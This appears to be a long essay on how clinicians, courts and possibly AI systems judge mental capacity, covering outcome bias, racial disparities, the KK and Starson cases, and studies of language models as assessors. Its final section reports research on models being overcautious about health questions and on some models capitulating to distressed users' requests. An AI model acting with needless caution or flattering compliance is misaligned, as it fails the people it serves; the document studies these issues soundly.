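Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth (2018), in *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, argue that doctors' values can settle what look like findings of fact. They compare two women with incurable lung cancer who asked a palliative care doctor to sedate them until they died. Sedation was allowed only if nothing else would control the patient's symptoms. High doses of cortisone controlled the first woman's nausea but changed the shape of her face, and she did not want her family to remember her "as a monster".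 Morphine would have controlled the second woman's pain, but it left her too dizzy to read. The doctor refused the first request, partly on the ground that vanity was no reason for sedation, and accepted the second. Both women had treatable symptoms and could not bear the side effects, so the doctor seems to have been judging whether being able to read matters more than appearance.

Lynøe and colleagues give an example from Swedish abortion law. Between 1946 and 1964, a woman could have an abortion on social grounds if two doctors believed her account of what having the child would do to her life. The doctors turned down most requests. Over the next ten years the number of abortions rose considerably, although the law did not change until 1975. Lynøe and colleagues think that doctors' values had changed, since women are unlikely to have suddenly become more truthful. Changes in who applied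 may explain some of the increase, but the example shows how findings can shift with opinion even when the legal test stays the same. Clinicians have at least as much discretion when they report that a patient "cannot weigh" the risks.

*Compulsory Interventions in Severe and Persistent Mental Illness* surveyed Swiss psychiatrists about patients with lasting mental illness whom two independent experts had found to have decision-making capacity. Some of the psychiatrists would have used coercion anyway, or did not seem to accept the experts' finding. The respondents were all German-speaking and made up only about 10% of Swiss psychiatrists, so the survey is better evidence that such views exist than of how common they are.

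### Judging by what happened next

Outcome bias arises after the choice, when relatives, managers and lawyers look back at the assessment. They know whether a patient who went home fell, which the assessor could not have known.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to survivors, he can expect about 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it, so the operation is a reasonable choice. The students rated his decision to have it 1.00 when he survived and 0.75 when he died. When his doctor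 made the decision, the ratings were 0.85 and −0.05. Across all the cases in which the patient decided, success raised the rating by an average of 0.48.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the success and failure versions, which is large for a psychology experiment. Even among participants who said the outcome should not count, the gap was 0.64.

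Both experiments show that people find fault with a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds and think luck should not matter, though neither asked clinicians to judge capacity. If a patient goes home against advice and breaks a hip, she will come back to the hospital and somebody may ask why the staff let her go, but nothing shows staff that a patient who went into care would have managed well at home. If staff learn from the mistakes they can see, they will become steadily more cautious. The Irish therapists said that colleagues feared legal action from families, and one complained that in planning a discharge "it's all the outcome for ourselves, rather than the patient".

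Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a patient has a serious fall and the capacity form contains only the word "Yes", a reviewer may reasonably wonder whether anyone asked the patient about falling. Full notes made at the time protect the assessor from that suspicion. They also protect later patients, because an assessor who has come to fear blame may judge their capacity less fairly.

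### Who gets assessed

Besides disagreement, race may affect whether staff question a patient's capacity. Psychiatrists at one urban American hospital reviewed 181 requests for a capacity assessment from 2018 and 2019. Black patients accounted for 43% of the requests but 18% of admissions, and White patients for 28% of the requests but 53% of admissions. That is roughly 7 requests per 1,000 admissions of Black patients and 1.5 per 1,000 admissions of White patients.

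This comparison does not adjust for age or illness, so some of the gap may have a medical cause. The psychiatrists found incapacity in 35 of the 75 Black patients and 27 of the 49 White patients, which is not a reliable difference in a sample this small. If ward doctors had been referring Black patients on much weaker grounds, the psychiatrists should have found incapacity in a much smaller share of them, unless the psychiatrists shared the bias. But the doctors may also have overlooked White patients who lacked capacity. In that case, those patients went without protection, and Black patients had to defend their right to decide more often.

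In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), two of whom worked on the review, suggest a partial explanation. Doctors tend to overestimate how well patients can follow medical information, most of all with Black patients, so a doctor who has explained an operation badly may conclude that the patient cannot understand it. *The Color of Autonomy* (2023), a commentary on this and related research, calls for closer study of medical authority and imbalances of power.

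A quarter of the requests for a capacity evaluation concerned patients who wanted to leave against medical advice. In 51 of the 181 cases the psychiatrists gave no verdict, in some because the real problem was something else. They found that 95 patients lacked capacity, but treatment changed for only 67 of them. For 16 of the other 28, the medical team followed the patient's original decision. For five, the person appointed to decide for the patient sided with the patient, although the President's Commission had expected substitutes usually to defer to the doctor.

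### Whether a sliding scale explains the pattern

Defenders of the clinicians can reply that going home alone with dementia is dangerous, and that staff who question that choice are using a sliding scale. Many of the patients whom staff overruled may also have lacked capacity by any test. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws*, a review of dementia care research, describes an English study of older people in which only one of the 40 with dementia could decide about treatment, and about a quarter could decide about hospital admission.

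The ward studies cannot show whether staff were responding to the disagreement or to the danger, because the patients who went against advice were also choosing the option that staff thought more dangerous. But questioning refusals more closely than agreement fits only some versions of the sliding scale. Giving up one's home for good is among the most serious decisions an old person can make. If seriousness alone raised the standard, staff would question patients who agree to go into care as closely as those who refuse. Under Buchanan and Brock's version, which compares the choice with the alternatives, staff could be justified in questioning only the refusals if the care home really is better for the patient, but staff who consider the risk of falls and ignore the loss of a home will nearly always think it is.

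The Swiss survey makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. The 242 doctors who would ask more of a patient who refuses chemotherapy are openly using a sliding scale. The 510 who would not ask more cannot defend themselves with the scale if in practice they judge refusing patients more strictly. The scale also doesn't justify the 125 who had to be personally convinced about assisted suicide, because it requires a patient to show enough ability, not to change the doctor's mind about suicide.

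The cases of the two women with lung cancer are also hard to explain by danger, since both asked for sedation until death. In the outcome bias experiments, the odds stayed the same and only the result changed, so a sliding scale cannot explain the difference in ratings. But those participants were judging other people's decisions for a study, with no patient in front of them. Lynøe and colleagues report research by Sjöstrand's team that is closer to capacity assessment, in which psychiatrists were inclined to judge patients competent when they agreed to the suggested treatment and incompetent when they disagreed. That pattern fits either explanation, and none of these studies used the two-by-two swap test that would tell the two apart.

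### Tools, training and better timing

The clearest evidence that guidance helps is the older finding that doctors agreed much more often after researchers gave them specific legal standards. But better agreement does not show that the doctors had stopped judging the patient's choice, because five doctors who all disapproved of a refusal could also agree.

Few doctors use structured interviews. In the Swiss survey, 72% had never heard of the MacCAT-T and 77% had never heard of the Aid to Capacity Evaluation. Of those who assessed capacity explicitly, 93% used their own unstructured questions. Most respondents (94%) called training rather or very useful, but about a third said they would use none of the tools on offer.

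Better evidence sometimes changes clinicians' findings about capacity. Staff on one English ward described Mrs Friar's home as "like a madhouse" and thought she and her husband were weird. After a home visit they spoke of the couple differently, found that she had capacity and let her go home. The setting also matters. The researchers watched a registrar crouch beside a patient during a ward round to ask about her memory and her worries about going home, while the consultant and the ward sister talked loudly about a lost referral. Poole and colleagues saw very little sign of the "all practicable steps" that the Act requires and recommend moving such decisions to rehabilitation units where staff have more time. Emmett and colleagues want more specific legal standards for decisions about where to live.

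Routine assessment, as the liaison nurse suggested, would also reach patients who agree. A ward could start with everyone who might have to move into care, and assess them before the team recommends a destination, so that the assessor doesn't yet know whether the patient will agree. A hospital could test this proposal by comparing the verdicts with those from wards that assess patients only after a dispute.

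Recent work has also examined the reasons for requesting an assessment. *Psychiatric patient capacity evaluations likely highlight other ethical issues*, by Kusterbeck, cites a 2025 study by Hamm and colleagues that measured how often other ethical problems accompany these evaluations. The article quotes Appel, who says an ethicist can reassure a doctor that deferring to a patient is both legally required and consistent with decency. This reassurance may help staff who look for incapacity because they fear being blamed, though it does not reduce the patient's risk of falling.

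## What courts do with unwise choices

Judges should find it harder than ward teams to pass off disagreement as incapacity. A ward team can just write "Yes" next to the question about weighing information, but a judge has to hear the person's side and give reasons that others can challenge. Judges have sometimes done it anyway, as in the *Rochdale* case, where almost the only evidence that the woman lacked capacity was her refusal of a caesarean. The Court of Protection's record looks better, though it is hard to say by how much.

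### The woman who wanted to go home

KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. She had moved to a rented bungalow after her husband died. Professionals who found that she lacked capacity placed her in a nursing home from July to October 2010 and again from July 2011. She challenged the second placement, and Mr Justice Baker heard the case in May 2012. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals told him that she lacked capacity to decide where to live.

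Baker disagreed with all the experts. *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a note by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers that sets out much of his judgment, calls this one of relatively few cases in which a court has gone against a consensus of experts. Baker warned of the "protection imperative", the pull towards the safer outcome that anyone helping a vulnerable adult may feel. An assessor who gives in to it decides that the person ought to care more about the security of a nursing home and less about the comfort of her own home, then reports that she cannot weigh the two. Baker included judges in the warning, and added that a court must be just as careful not to be swayed by sympathy for a person's wish to go home.

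He said there was a real danger that the professionals had reasoned this way, but he did not find that any of them had. His criticism of the choice they had put to KK was more definite. The council had never worked out a complete package of care for the bungalow, so KK did not have full details of the help she might get there. Baker held that she should have been asked to weigh the nursing home against a return home with all practicable support. A woman who says she will manage at home seems not to understand her condition if she means alone, but she may be right if she means with four visits a day and someone sitting with her at night.

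The council relied heavily on her use of an emergency lifeline, which she had rung 1,097 times between January and July 2011, or five or six times a day. Baker accepted that she might not fully understand why she rang, but not that this made her incapable of deciding where to live. He thought the council could have tried written reminders or a night sitter. He took the same view of her failure to eat and drink enough, remarking that other older people were fussy about food too.

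KK's own evidence persuaded Baker. She knew that she depended on carers for everything, that she might be lonely, and that nights alone would be more dangerous. If she fell and died on the floor, she said, "then I die on the floor". Earlier that year she had chosen to skip her daily visits to the bungalow because of the weather, which Baker took as clear evidence that she could weigh information. She needed to grasp only the salient details. In a 2011 case summarised in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case*, he had held that setting the test too high for questions such as residence risks discriminating against people with a mental disability. The council had to prove that KK lacked capacity, and it did not do so.

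Part of Baker's judgment comes close to the reasoning he warned against, though here it favoured KK. He called the benefit of being in her own home "immeasurable" and thought that most people in her position would probably take a similar view. What most people would choose is fair evidence, but KK was fortunate that the judge agreed with her about how much being at home mattered. The decision to let Ms C refuse dialysis is better evidence that a judge can keep to the rule, since MacDonald plainly did not share her values.

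The barristers also suggest that the case might have gone very differently if KK had been unable to give evidence. Someone with the same abilities who was too ill or frightened to speak to the judge might well have stayed in the nursing home.

### The reasons judges give

Kane and colleagues searched 433 judgments from the Court of Protection and the Court of Appeal, all available by September 2018, to find out what courts usually do. In 131 of them, a judge or an expert explained why someone had or lacked capacity for a particular decision. The researchers divided these explanations into 1,416 passages and sorted them into nine kinds of reason. Two researchers who coded the same sample separately agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.63).

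| Ability that the passage describes as present or missing | Passages |
|---|---|
| To appreciate how the information applies to oneself | 585 |
| To grasp information or concepts | 284 |
| To reason | 213 |
| To remember | 192 |
| To imagine or think in the abstract | 113 |
| To value or care about what is at stake | 60 |
| To give coherent reasons | 58 |
| To express a stable preference | 34 |
| To think the decision through without acting on impulse | 24 |

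(The figures add up to more than 1,416 because some passages fitted more than one kind.)

Judges found that the person lacked capacity for every decision at issue in 95 of the 131 cases (73%), and for some of the decisions in ten more. They found capacity for every decision in only 19. This imbalance does not show bias, because the researchers studied published judgments, a small share of the court's work, and cases seldom get that far unless somebody already seriously doubts the person's capacity.

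The most common reason, whatever the diagnosis, concerned appreciation, an ability that Parliament left out of the Act. Judges and experts linked appreciation sometimes to "understand" and sometimes to "use or weigh", and it accounted for over 40% of the passages under each. They did not link another 260 passages about appreciation to any part of the test. Across all nine kinds of reason, 600 passages (42%) had no explicit link to any of the statutory criteria.

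This looseness could let a judgment about the choice pass as a judgment about ability. Suppose an expert writes that a woman "lacks insight into her care needs". To connect this to using or weighing information, he would have to name a fact, such as her six falls since Christmas, and show that she cannot take it into account. Without that step, "lacks insight" may mean only that she does not want to go into a home. The ward team that sent Mr Collier into care understood his resistance in much the same way.

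The 42% figure does not prove that any judge reasoned like this. It is a share of passages, not of judgments. Half the judgments contained at least seven passages, so a judge might leave several unconnected to the Act's criteria and still base the conclusion on the Act. Some judges may have thought the connection too obvious to spell out. Kane and colleagues point out that lacking any one of the nine abilities could plausibly lead someone to fail the statutory test. Tying every reason to a criterion would not solve the problem, because an assessor who dislikes a refusal can write "cannot weigh" as easily as "lacks insight".

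The study was also not designed to detect outcome reasoning. The researchers collected statements about abilities, so if the danger of a choice swayed a judge, the case would still appear in their data under whichever ability the judgment cited. A swap test might reveal the difference, but it would mean holding the same trial twice with only the person's choice changed, which is impossible.

Expert witnesses have considerable influence on these judgments. Judges accepted some or all of the expert evidence in 90% of the cases that had any, although "some" includes accepting a diagnosis and rejecting the conclusion drawn from it. The same team's earlier study examined 40 disputes about capacity before the Court of Protection. Experts or professionals disagreed with each other in 15, and in four more the judge departed from their consensus, as Baker did with KK. In nearly half of the disputes,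 then, a person's right to decide depended on whose opinion the judge preferred. Because these were contested cases, they do not show how often assessors disagree in general.

### Professor Starson's medication

In one Canadian case, judges agreed on most of the law but read the same record in opposite ways. The case concerned Scott Starson, who had no formal training in physics but had published papers in the field, one with a Stanford professor, and physicists let him use the title of professor. Psychiatric hospitals in the United States and Canada had admitted him often since 1985, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In the late 1990s he was in hospital in Ontario under a 12-month order, after he was found not criminally responsible for making death threats.

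His doctors proposed antipsychotic drugs and mood stabilisers. He refused because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking so much that he could not work on physics. He said the normal state of mind that the doctors hoped to restore was "so boring it would be like death". He was willing to continue psychotherapy.

Under Ontario's statute, patients are capable if they can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their decision. In 1999, the province's Consent and Capacity Board, which reviews doctors' findings, found Starson incapable. A judge overturned the Board's decision, and Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed with her. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his right to refuse treatment, six to three.

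Both sides agreed that a patient can reject a diagnosis or a beneficial treatment and still have capacity. They also agreed that the test is whether a patient is able to appreciate the consequences, not whether he actually does. They disagreed about a patient who seems not to appreciate the consequences at all.

In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), Justice Major, writing for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada, held that when a patient fails to appreciate the consequences of a treatment decision, the Consent and Capacity Board must find out why. The doctor may never have explained the risk properly, in which case the patient's ignorance is not evidence that he lacks capacity. A finding of incapacity is justified only if the mental disorder prevents him from appreciating the consequences. Major also held that a patient need not call his condition an illness, so long as he can recognise that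 it affects him.

Chief Justice McLachlin, in dissent, replied that a board can judge a person's ability only by what the person says and does. Starson had said that medication had "no benefits", and his doctors could not get him to discuss the matter. She thought the Board was entitled to conclude that his delusions had left him unable to consider the evidence. The table compares how each side treated the main points.

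| Evidence | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| He admitted manic symptoms and "mental problems" but denied having an illness | He knew that his mind did not work normally, which was enough | He denied having a disorder, so he could not relate the treatment to himself |
| He saw no benefit in the drugs | Earlier drugs had failed, and his doctors were unsure about new ones | He could not consider even a possible benefit |
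| Nobody asked him at the hearing whether he might get worse without treatment | The Board had no basis for finding that he could not appreciate this | The question would have been pointless, because he denied that his condition did him any harm |
| The Board began by expressing "great sadness" at his situation | The Board let its view of his best interests influence its finding | The Board was only expressing concern before it turned to capacity |

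Major's question is a good safeguard against outcome reasoning, because an assessor who has to explain why a patient does not appreciate something cannot just say that the patient disagrees. In KK's case, asking it would have led assessors straight to the missing care package. The question works less well with a patient who will not talk. One of Starson's psychiatrists had great difficulty getting him to say what he thought of his condition, and a refusal to discuss it may come from delusion or from having had the same conversation for 14 years.

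The judges disagreed less about capacity than the six-to-three vote suggests, because they were reviewing the Board's decision and not assessing Starson afresh. McLachlin asked only whether the Board could reasonably have reached its conclusion. She did not say that she would have reached it herself, so part of her disagreement with Major was about how far a court should trust a specialist board that had seen the patient.

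Major insisted that the wisdom of the refusal had no bearing on the case, yet he spent several paragraphs on whether the drugs would work. One doctor had said that only 60% of patients respond well to new treatment of this kind, and the other could not say whether Starson would function normally on it. McLachlin objected that efficacy was not the issue. Major had a reason to raise it, because a patient cannot be faulted for failing to recognize a benefit that may not exist. But if the drugs had helped 95% of such patients, this part of his argument would have failed, and Starson would have looked less capable although nothing in his mind had changed. According to *The Supreme Court of Canada at the Limits of Decisional Capacity*, both sides expressly excluded best interests from the inquiry, but the decision arguably shows how hard they are to keep out.

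In the spring of 2005, when his psychiatrist feared that he might die, the Board again found Starson incapable of consenting to treatment. His condition may have changed since 2003, so this finding does not show that the majority was wrong then.

### Capacity first, welfare second

English courts try to keep best interests out of the capacity question by settling capacity first. In *Bristol City Council v CC & Ors*, Theis (2026) said the court would decide where CC should live, what care CC should have and whom CC should see only if CC lacked capacity in those areas. In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Cobb (2025) began from the presumption of capacity, which he called the Act's "underpinning philosophy".

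Taking the questions in this order makes a judge commit to a finding about ability before deciding what would be best. The judge may still hear about the danger first, and it can be extreme. *London Borough of Lewisham v SL & Anor* concerns a woman who lived at her parents' home with a carer beside her every night but kept running away. The police had received repeated allegations that she had suffered serious sexual harm. In June 2024 she ran away, took cocaine and had a seizure, and doctors kept her in an induced coma for 18 days.

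An expert found in February 2023 that SL lacked capacity, more than a year before the coma, so that finding cannot have depended on it. Anyone who assessed her afterwards would know about the coma and could fairly ask whether she was able to take such dangers into account when she decided to leave. But the coma does not show that she was unable to, because people with capacity also take cocaine and have seizures. An assessor who has read about those 18 days may also find it hard to listen to her answers with an open mind.

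The law adds to the pressure to find incapacity. Once a judge finds that someone has capacity, the Court of Protection has no further power over the matter, however great the danger. If the judge finds incapacity instead, the court can weigh the danger against the person's wishes and may still let her do much of what she wants. A conscientious judge in real doubt could therefore see a finding of incapacity as more careful, although the burden of proof favours a finding of capacity.

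Coggon and Kong, in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, examined how judges treat unwise choices and concluded that the unwise-decision rule and the best-interests rule are "problematically irreconcilable". That seems logically too strong, because the first rule limits how courts may find incapacity and the second applies only once they have found it. It is a fair description of borderline cases, though. If a judge puts the chance that someone has capacity at 51%, nobody may interfere with their disastrous choice, but at 49% other people decide what is good for them.

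### The rule outside the courtroom

When staff doubt someone's capacity, the case rarely reaches a judge. In 2014 a House of Lords committee reported on how the Act was working for people whose cases do not reach court. *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords* (UK Parliament, 2014) gives the committee's key finding that social workers, health professionals and others involved in care did not know about the Act and were failing to implement it.

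The legal scholar Peter Bartlett advised the committee and described its findings in *Good Act, Poor Implementation* (2014). Staff seemed to assess capacity when they saw a risk or when something unusual happened, such as the person becoming unruly or violent. They relied heavily on how wise a decision looked when they applied the Act, and concern for safety overwhelmed the aim of letting people decide. The committee found little evidence that people received the support the Act requires. These findings fit what researchers saw on the English wards.

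The committee also found the opposite abuse. Some providers used the presumption of capacity to excuse poor care, or no care at all, on the highly doubtful ground that the person had capacity and had agreed to it. This was most evident where it saved the provider money. A man who is said to have chosen to go without help with washing is cheaper to look after, and a provider who presumes that he has capacity has no reason to ask whether he understood what he was giving up. The unwise-decision rule protects people from being overruled, but providers can also use it to justify leaving them without help.

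To reach these findings, the committee questioned 61 witnesses at 15 public hearings and accepted 206 written submissions, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2*. Its members also met adults with learning disabilities. People who write to a parliamentary committee often have a grievance or a cause, and nobody was monitoring the Act systematically, so the committee could not say how common the abuses were. It received little evidence about property and money, which make up most of the Court of Protection's work, and warned against assuming that the Act worked well in areas it had heard nothing about.

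Its chairman, Lord Hardie, told the Lords a year later that the Government had hoped for "a quiet revolution in public attitudes and practice". He said that after ten years this had not happened, and that the Government accepted the finding that the Act was not widely implemented. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 10th March 2015* (2015) reproduces the debate.

The committee was broadly sympathetic to the court. It wanted cases to go to court when all the carers agree on a decision and only the person objects, which was close to KK's situation. A judge can correct a bad assessment only if somebody brings the case, but the committee found that public authorities did not always know they had a duty to bring cases like these. A decade later, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental capacity myths* (2025) quoted a finding that many managers and care staff knew the Act's principles but lacked confidence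 in applying them, and that this showed in their records and capacity assessments.

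## Whether an AI assessor would judge the outcome

Staff who know the Mental Capacity Act's principles but lack confidence in applying them may soon ask for help from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can read a patient's file in seconds and write a report that covers every part of the statutory test, but it is harder to know whether the report would describe her reasoning or present a judgement of her choice as an assessment of it. Only one study seems to have collected AI systems' opinions on real people's capacity, and it does not settle the question.

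Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, used the files of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent for assessment between 2018 and 2024. A forensic physician, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had examined each person and recommended one of five results under the Turkish Civil Code. The researchers turned each file into a short anonymous summary that left out the doctors' conclusion. They gave the summary and the relevant articles of the Code to three models released in late 2025, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and told each to choose one result and justify it briefly.

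Gemini agreed with the doctors in 86.3% of cases, ChatGPT in 82.5% and Claude in 79.5%. The differences between the three could easily be chance. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. A program that always answered "full guardianship" would have agreed in 65.8% of cases. The models' success varied a great deal with what the doctors had recommended. (The table leaves out a fifth result, guardianship for people who squander money or have an addiction, because it came up only once.)

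| Doctors' recommendation | People | ChatGPT agreed | Gemini agreed | Claude agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency | 154 | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of age, disability or illness | 27 | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions | 18 | 17% | 78% | 17% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 91% | 94% | 97% |

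### A test with no choice in it

The example summary that Aydogan and colleagues print describes a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. It lists her drugs, her scores of 17 out of 30 on a short test of memory and orientation and 45 out of 100 on a scale of everyday tasks, and the examiners' findings, such as "impaired insight and judgment". It does not mention any decision she faced, what she wanted or why. An assessor cannot judge the outcome of a choice that isn't recorded, so the study cannot show whether these models would apply an outcome test.

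The models could have scored well with a status test. The doctors recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia and for 23 of the 24 with moderate to severe intellectual disability. They recommended a legal adviser for 9 of the 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of the 39 with no diagnosis. If these groups don't overlap, a rule based only on diagnosis would have matched the doctors in 158 of 187 cases, or 84%. The comparison favors the rule, because the rule was derived from the same cases. But it shows that a model could do well with little information about anyone's reasoning.

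Turkish law partly explains this. Full guardianship there depends on whether mental illness or deficiency leaves someone unable to manage their affairs, in need of constant care or a danger to others, not on whether they can make a particular decision. The models answered the question the researchers gave them, which differs from the one in the English Act.

The models did worst on guardianship at the person's own request, usually recommending full guardianship instead. This is the only category that depends on what the person wants, but the summaries left out whether the person had made a request, because the court files did not reliably record it. That omission explains some of the errors. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had, but they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. The error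 is serious because it replaces a measure the person asks for with one a court imposes.

The doctors' recommendation was also the reference standard, so a model was scored as correct whenever it agreed with them, even if their judgement was biased. Suppose that 100 patients with capacity refuse treatment and that the clinicians who set the standard wrongly find 40 of them incapable. An AI system that found all 100 capable would score 60%, and one that copied the clinicians' mistakes would score 100%. On the English wards, a system would have been marked wrong for finding that Mr Collier, who had turned down carers, could decide where to live. Using different experts would not remove the problem if Banner is right that judging how well a patient weighs information always involves a norm.

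### Learning from people's verdicts

An AI assessor could pick up outcome reasoning from its training records. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, doctors interview only the 89 who refuse treatment and find that 51 of them lack capacity. They presume that the 911 who accept have capacity and record them as having it. A system trained on these records would learn that 57% of patients who refuse lack capacity and that no patient who accepts does. In fact 208 of those who accept, or 23%, lack it, but the records don't show this because the hospital assesses only patients who refuse.

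Nobody seems to have built a capacity tool this way, so this is conjecture. MacIntyre and colleagues do warn that AI could perpetuate or even magnify the biases already in capacity assessments. They add that doctors might not notice, because doctors cannot see how a particular piece of biased information affected the result.

General-purpose models learn from a vast range of writing, including research on human bias, but this may not help them avoid it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value and added that people preferred one of them. The models then tended to choose the preferred currency, though less often when doing so cost them more. In another experiment, they gave the models abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The papers presented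 loss aversion as a bias, but the more of it a paper reported, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were.

Similarly, a model trained on research about doctors who doubt patients' capacity because they refuse treatment might copy the doctors. The analogy is loose because the experiments involved small bets, both models are now old, and the prompt in the loss-aversion experiment instructed them to answer using only the information supplied, which probably encouraged copying.

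A study of Polish disability assessments comes closer to the work of a capacity assessor. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia, and asked whether each person needed constant or long-term care because of a limited ability to live independently. The physicians and psychologists rated the people's functioning similarly, but the psychologists recommended care more often. The models recommended it about as often as the physicians.

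The difference came from how each group interpreted "basic life needs". Most physicians thought of washing, dressing and eating, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models followed the physicians' reading. The law did not specify which reading was correct, and anyone who bought one of these systems would have got the physicians' reading without being told there was a choice. The phrase "use or weigh" is at least as open to interpretation.

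### Reading the choice first

A referral for a capacity assessment usually begins with the patient's choice, because that is what worries people. A model that reads the file from the top will therefore see "refuses dialysis" before anything the patient said. It is unknown whether this affects how the model interprets the patient's answers, and the evidence on order effects in general is mixed. Wodziński and colleagues put the bad news first in some case descriptions and spread it evenly through others, and found no significant effect on the models or the experts. However, their samples were small and the change may have been too subtle. In some simulated criminal cases, the order of the evidence has affected models' verdicts.

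Developers could at first withhold the patient's choice from the model. An interviewer might ask the patient to explain her condition, the treatment and what would happen with and without it before asking what she has decided, and give the model only the transcript up to that last question. This would work for understanding and for much of appreciation, but not for reasoning, because nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from a patient's reasons without knowing the conclusion. The model would have to see the choice at a second stage, where it would judge only whether the choice fits what she had already said. If it then lowered its earlier scores for understanding, the hospital would know that the choice had affected them.

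Hiding the choice would not stop a model from being swayed by the way a patient talks. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases that only sound like reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", significantly influenced models judging answers. A process test is especially vulnerable to this. A retired lawyer who says "on the one hand" may seem to weigh her options better than a farmer who says he has made up his mind, even if the farmer has thought about it for longer.

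Candour may count against patients too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models blamed the narrators of personal stories more when the narrators criticised themselves, and self-justification tended to backfire. The models were judging fault in disputes rather than capacity. But a patient who admits that her refusal is probably stupid shows that she sees the other side of the argument, and an assessor that took the remark at face value would mark her down for it.

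### Caution and compliance

Companies train their models to avoid causing harm, so a model assessing capacity might treat a dangerous refusal as a harm to prevent. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that models are already too cautious about health. They think a "better safe than sorry" answer can feed the fears of people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that it often protects the company more than the user. Their evidence is slight, because they put only 21 questions to three chatbots, one author labelled the answers, and a second person who checked ten of them agreed only moderately.

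A cautious model would not necessarily find a patient incapable either, because treating a capable patient by force is also a harm. A model trained to avoid harm could err in either direction, depending on which harm its training emphasised. An assessor who judges the choice itself would probably also blame people for bad choices, and models seem less inclined to do this than people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and models read about patients whose own behaviour had contributed to their illness. On a seven-point scale, people rated the patients' fault at 4.84 on average, and models rated it at 2.90. The models also rated it as more unfair to consider such behaviour when allocating treatment than people did.

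That is some evidence against the fear that AI would be judgmental about unwise choices, but it is weaker than it looks. An assessor might not blame a man for smoking because his health is his own business, or because he could not help it, and an assessor who believes the second is closer to finding that he lacks capacity. The models also held the patients less responsible for their diseases than people did, so the second reason may account for some of the difference.

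A model may also give people whatever they ask for. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, ran 900 conversations with Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. In each, a user in acute distress says that people look down on them, then asks for a luxury item that would impress others, a way to meet someone famous, or help with slimming drugs and cosmetic surgery. GPT went along with the request in 91% of conversations and Grok in 99%, though both usually told the user that it would not solve the problem. Claude never went along, and it gave no shopping advice when asked about a designer bag.

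If GPT or Grok assessed capacity in the same way, it might tell the woman who thinks her gangrenous foot is only bruised that she is mistaken, and then certify her refusal. A swap test would not catch this. Lee's experiment shows that models from different companies can treat the same vulnerable person in opposite ways, but it does not show that GPT or Grok would certify her refusal. Adults don't have to prove capacity before they buy a handbag, so the two models that answered the question were arguably respecting the user, and the one that refused was protecting someone who had not asked for protection.

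### Who the model is working for

The instructions a hospital writes may matter as much as the model it buys. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases about rare diseases. Each case ended with two defensible options that served different values, such as following the patient's wishes or doing what was best for the patient's health. When those two values conflicted, the models consistently favoured the patient's wishes. An assessor with that leaning would be less likely to override an unwise refusal.

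How often the GPT models chose the patient's wishes depended on who was making the decision. The researchers analysed only these models in this way. The odds of choosing the patient's wishes were 5.71 times as high when the case described an individual decider as when it described a committee. For example, a model that chose the patient's wishes in 30% of the committee cases would choose them in 71% of the cases with an individual decider. For a medical team, the odds were 3.72 times those for a committee.

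The researchers did not vary the decider within a single case, and committees appeared mostly in cases about allocating scarce resources, so some of the gap may come from the kind of case and not from the word "committee". The result still matters for capacity, where the question is who should decide. A model that favours the patient's wishes when the patient is deciding, and something else when a panel is, may take its answer to that question from how the request is worded.

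Aydogan and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model that it was assisting a medical board. They did not test whether its recommendations would change if it were told that it was assisting the patient's solicitor, or not told whom it was assisting. If the recommendations did change, the hospital and the patient could each commission an AI report on the same interview and receive opposite findings.

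### Explanations that come after the verdict

Several ward teams in England recorded a conclusion but not how they reached it. A language model will always supply an explanation, but this may make matters worse. Aydogan and colleagues asked models for a category first and a justification second. Unless a model worked through the case before answering, as some do, its justification could not have influenced the category it chose.

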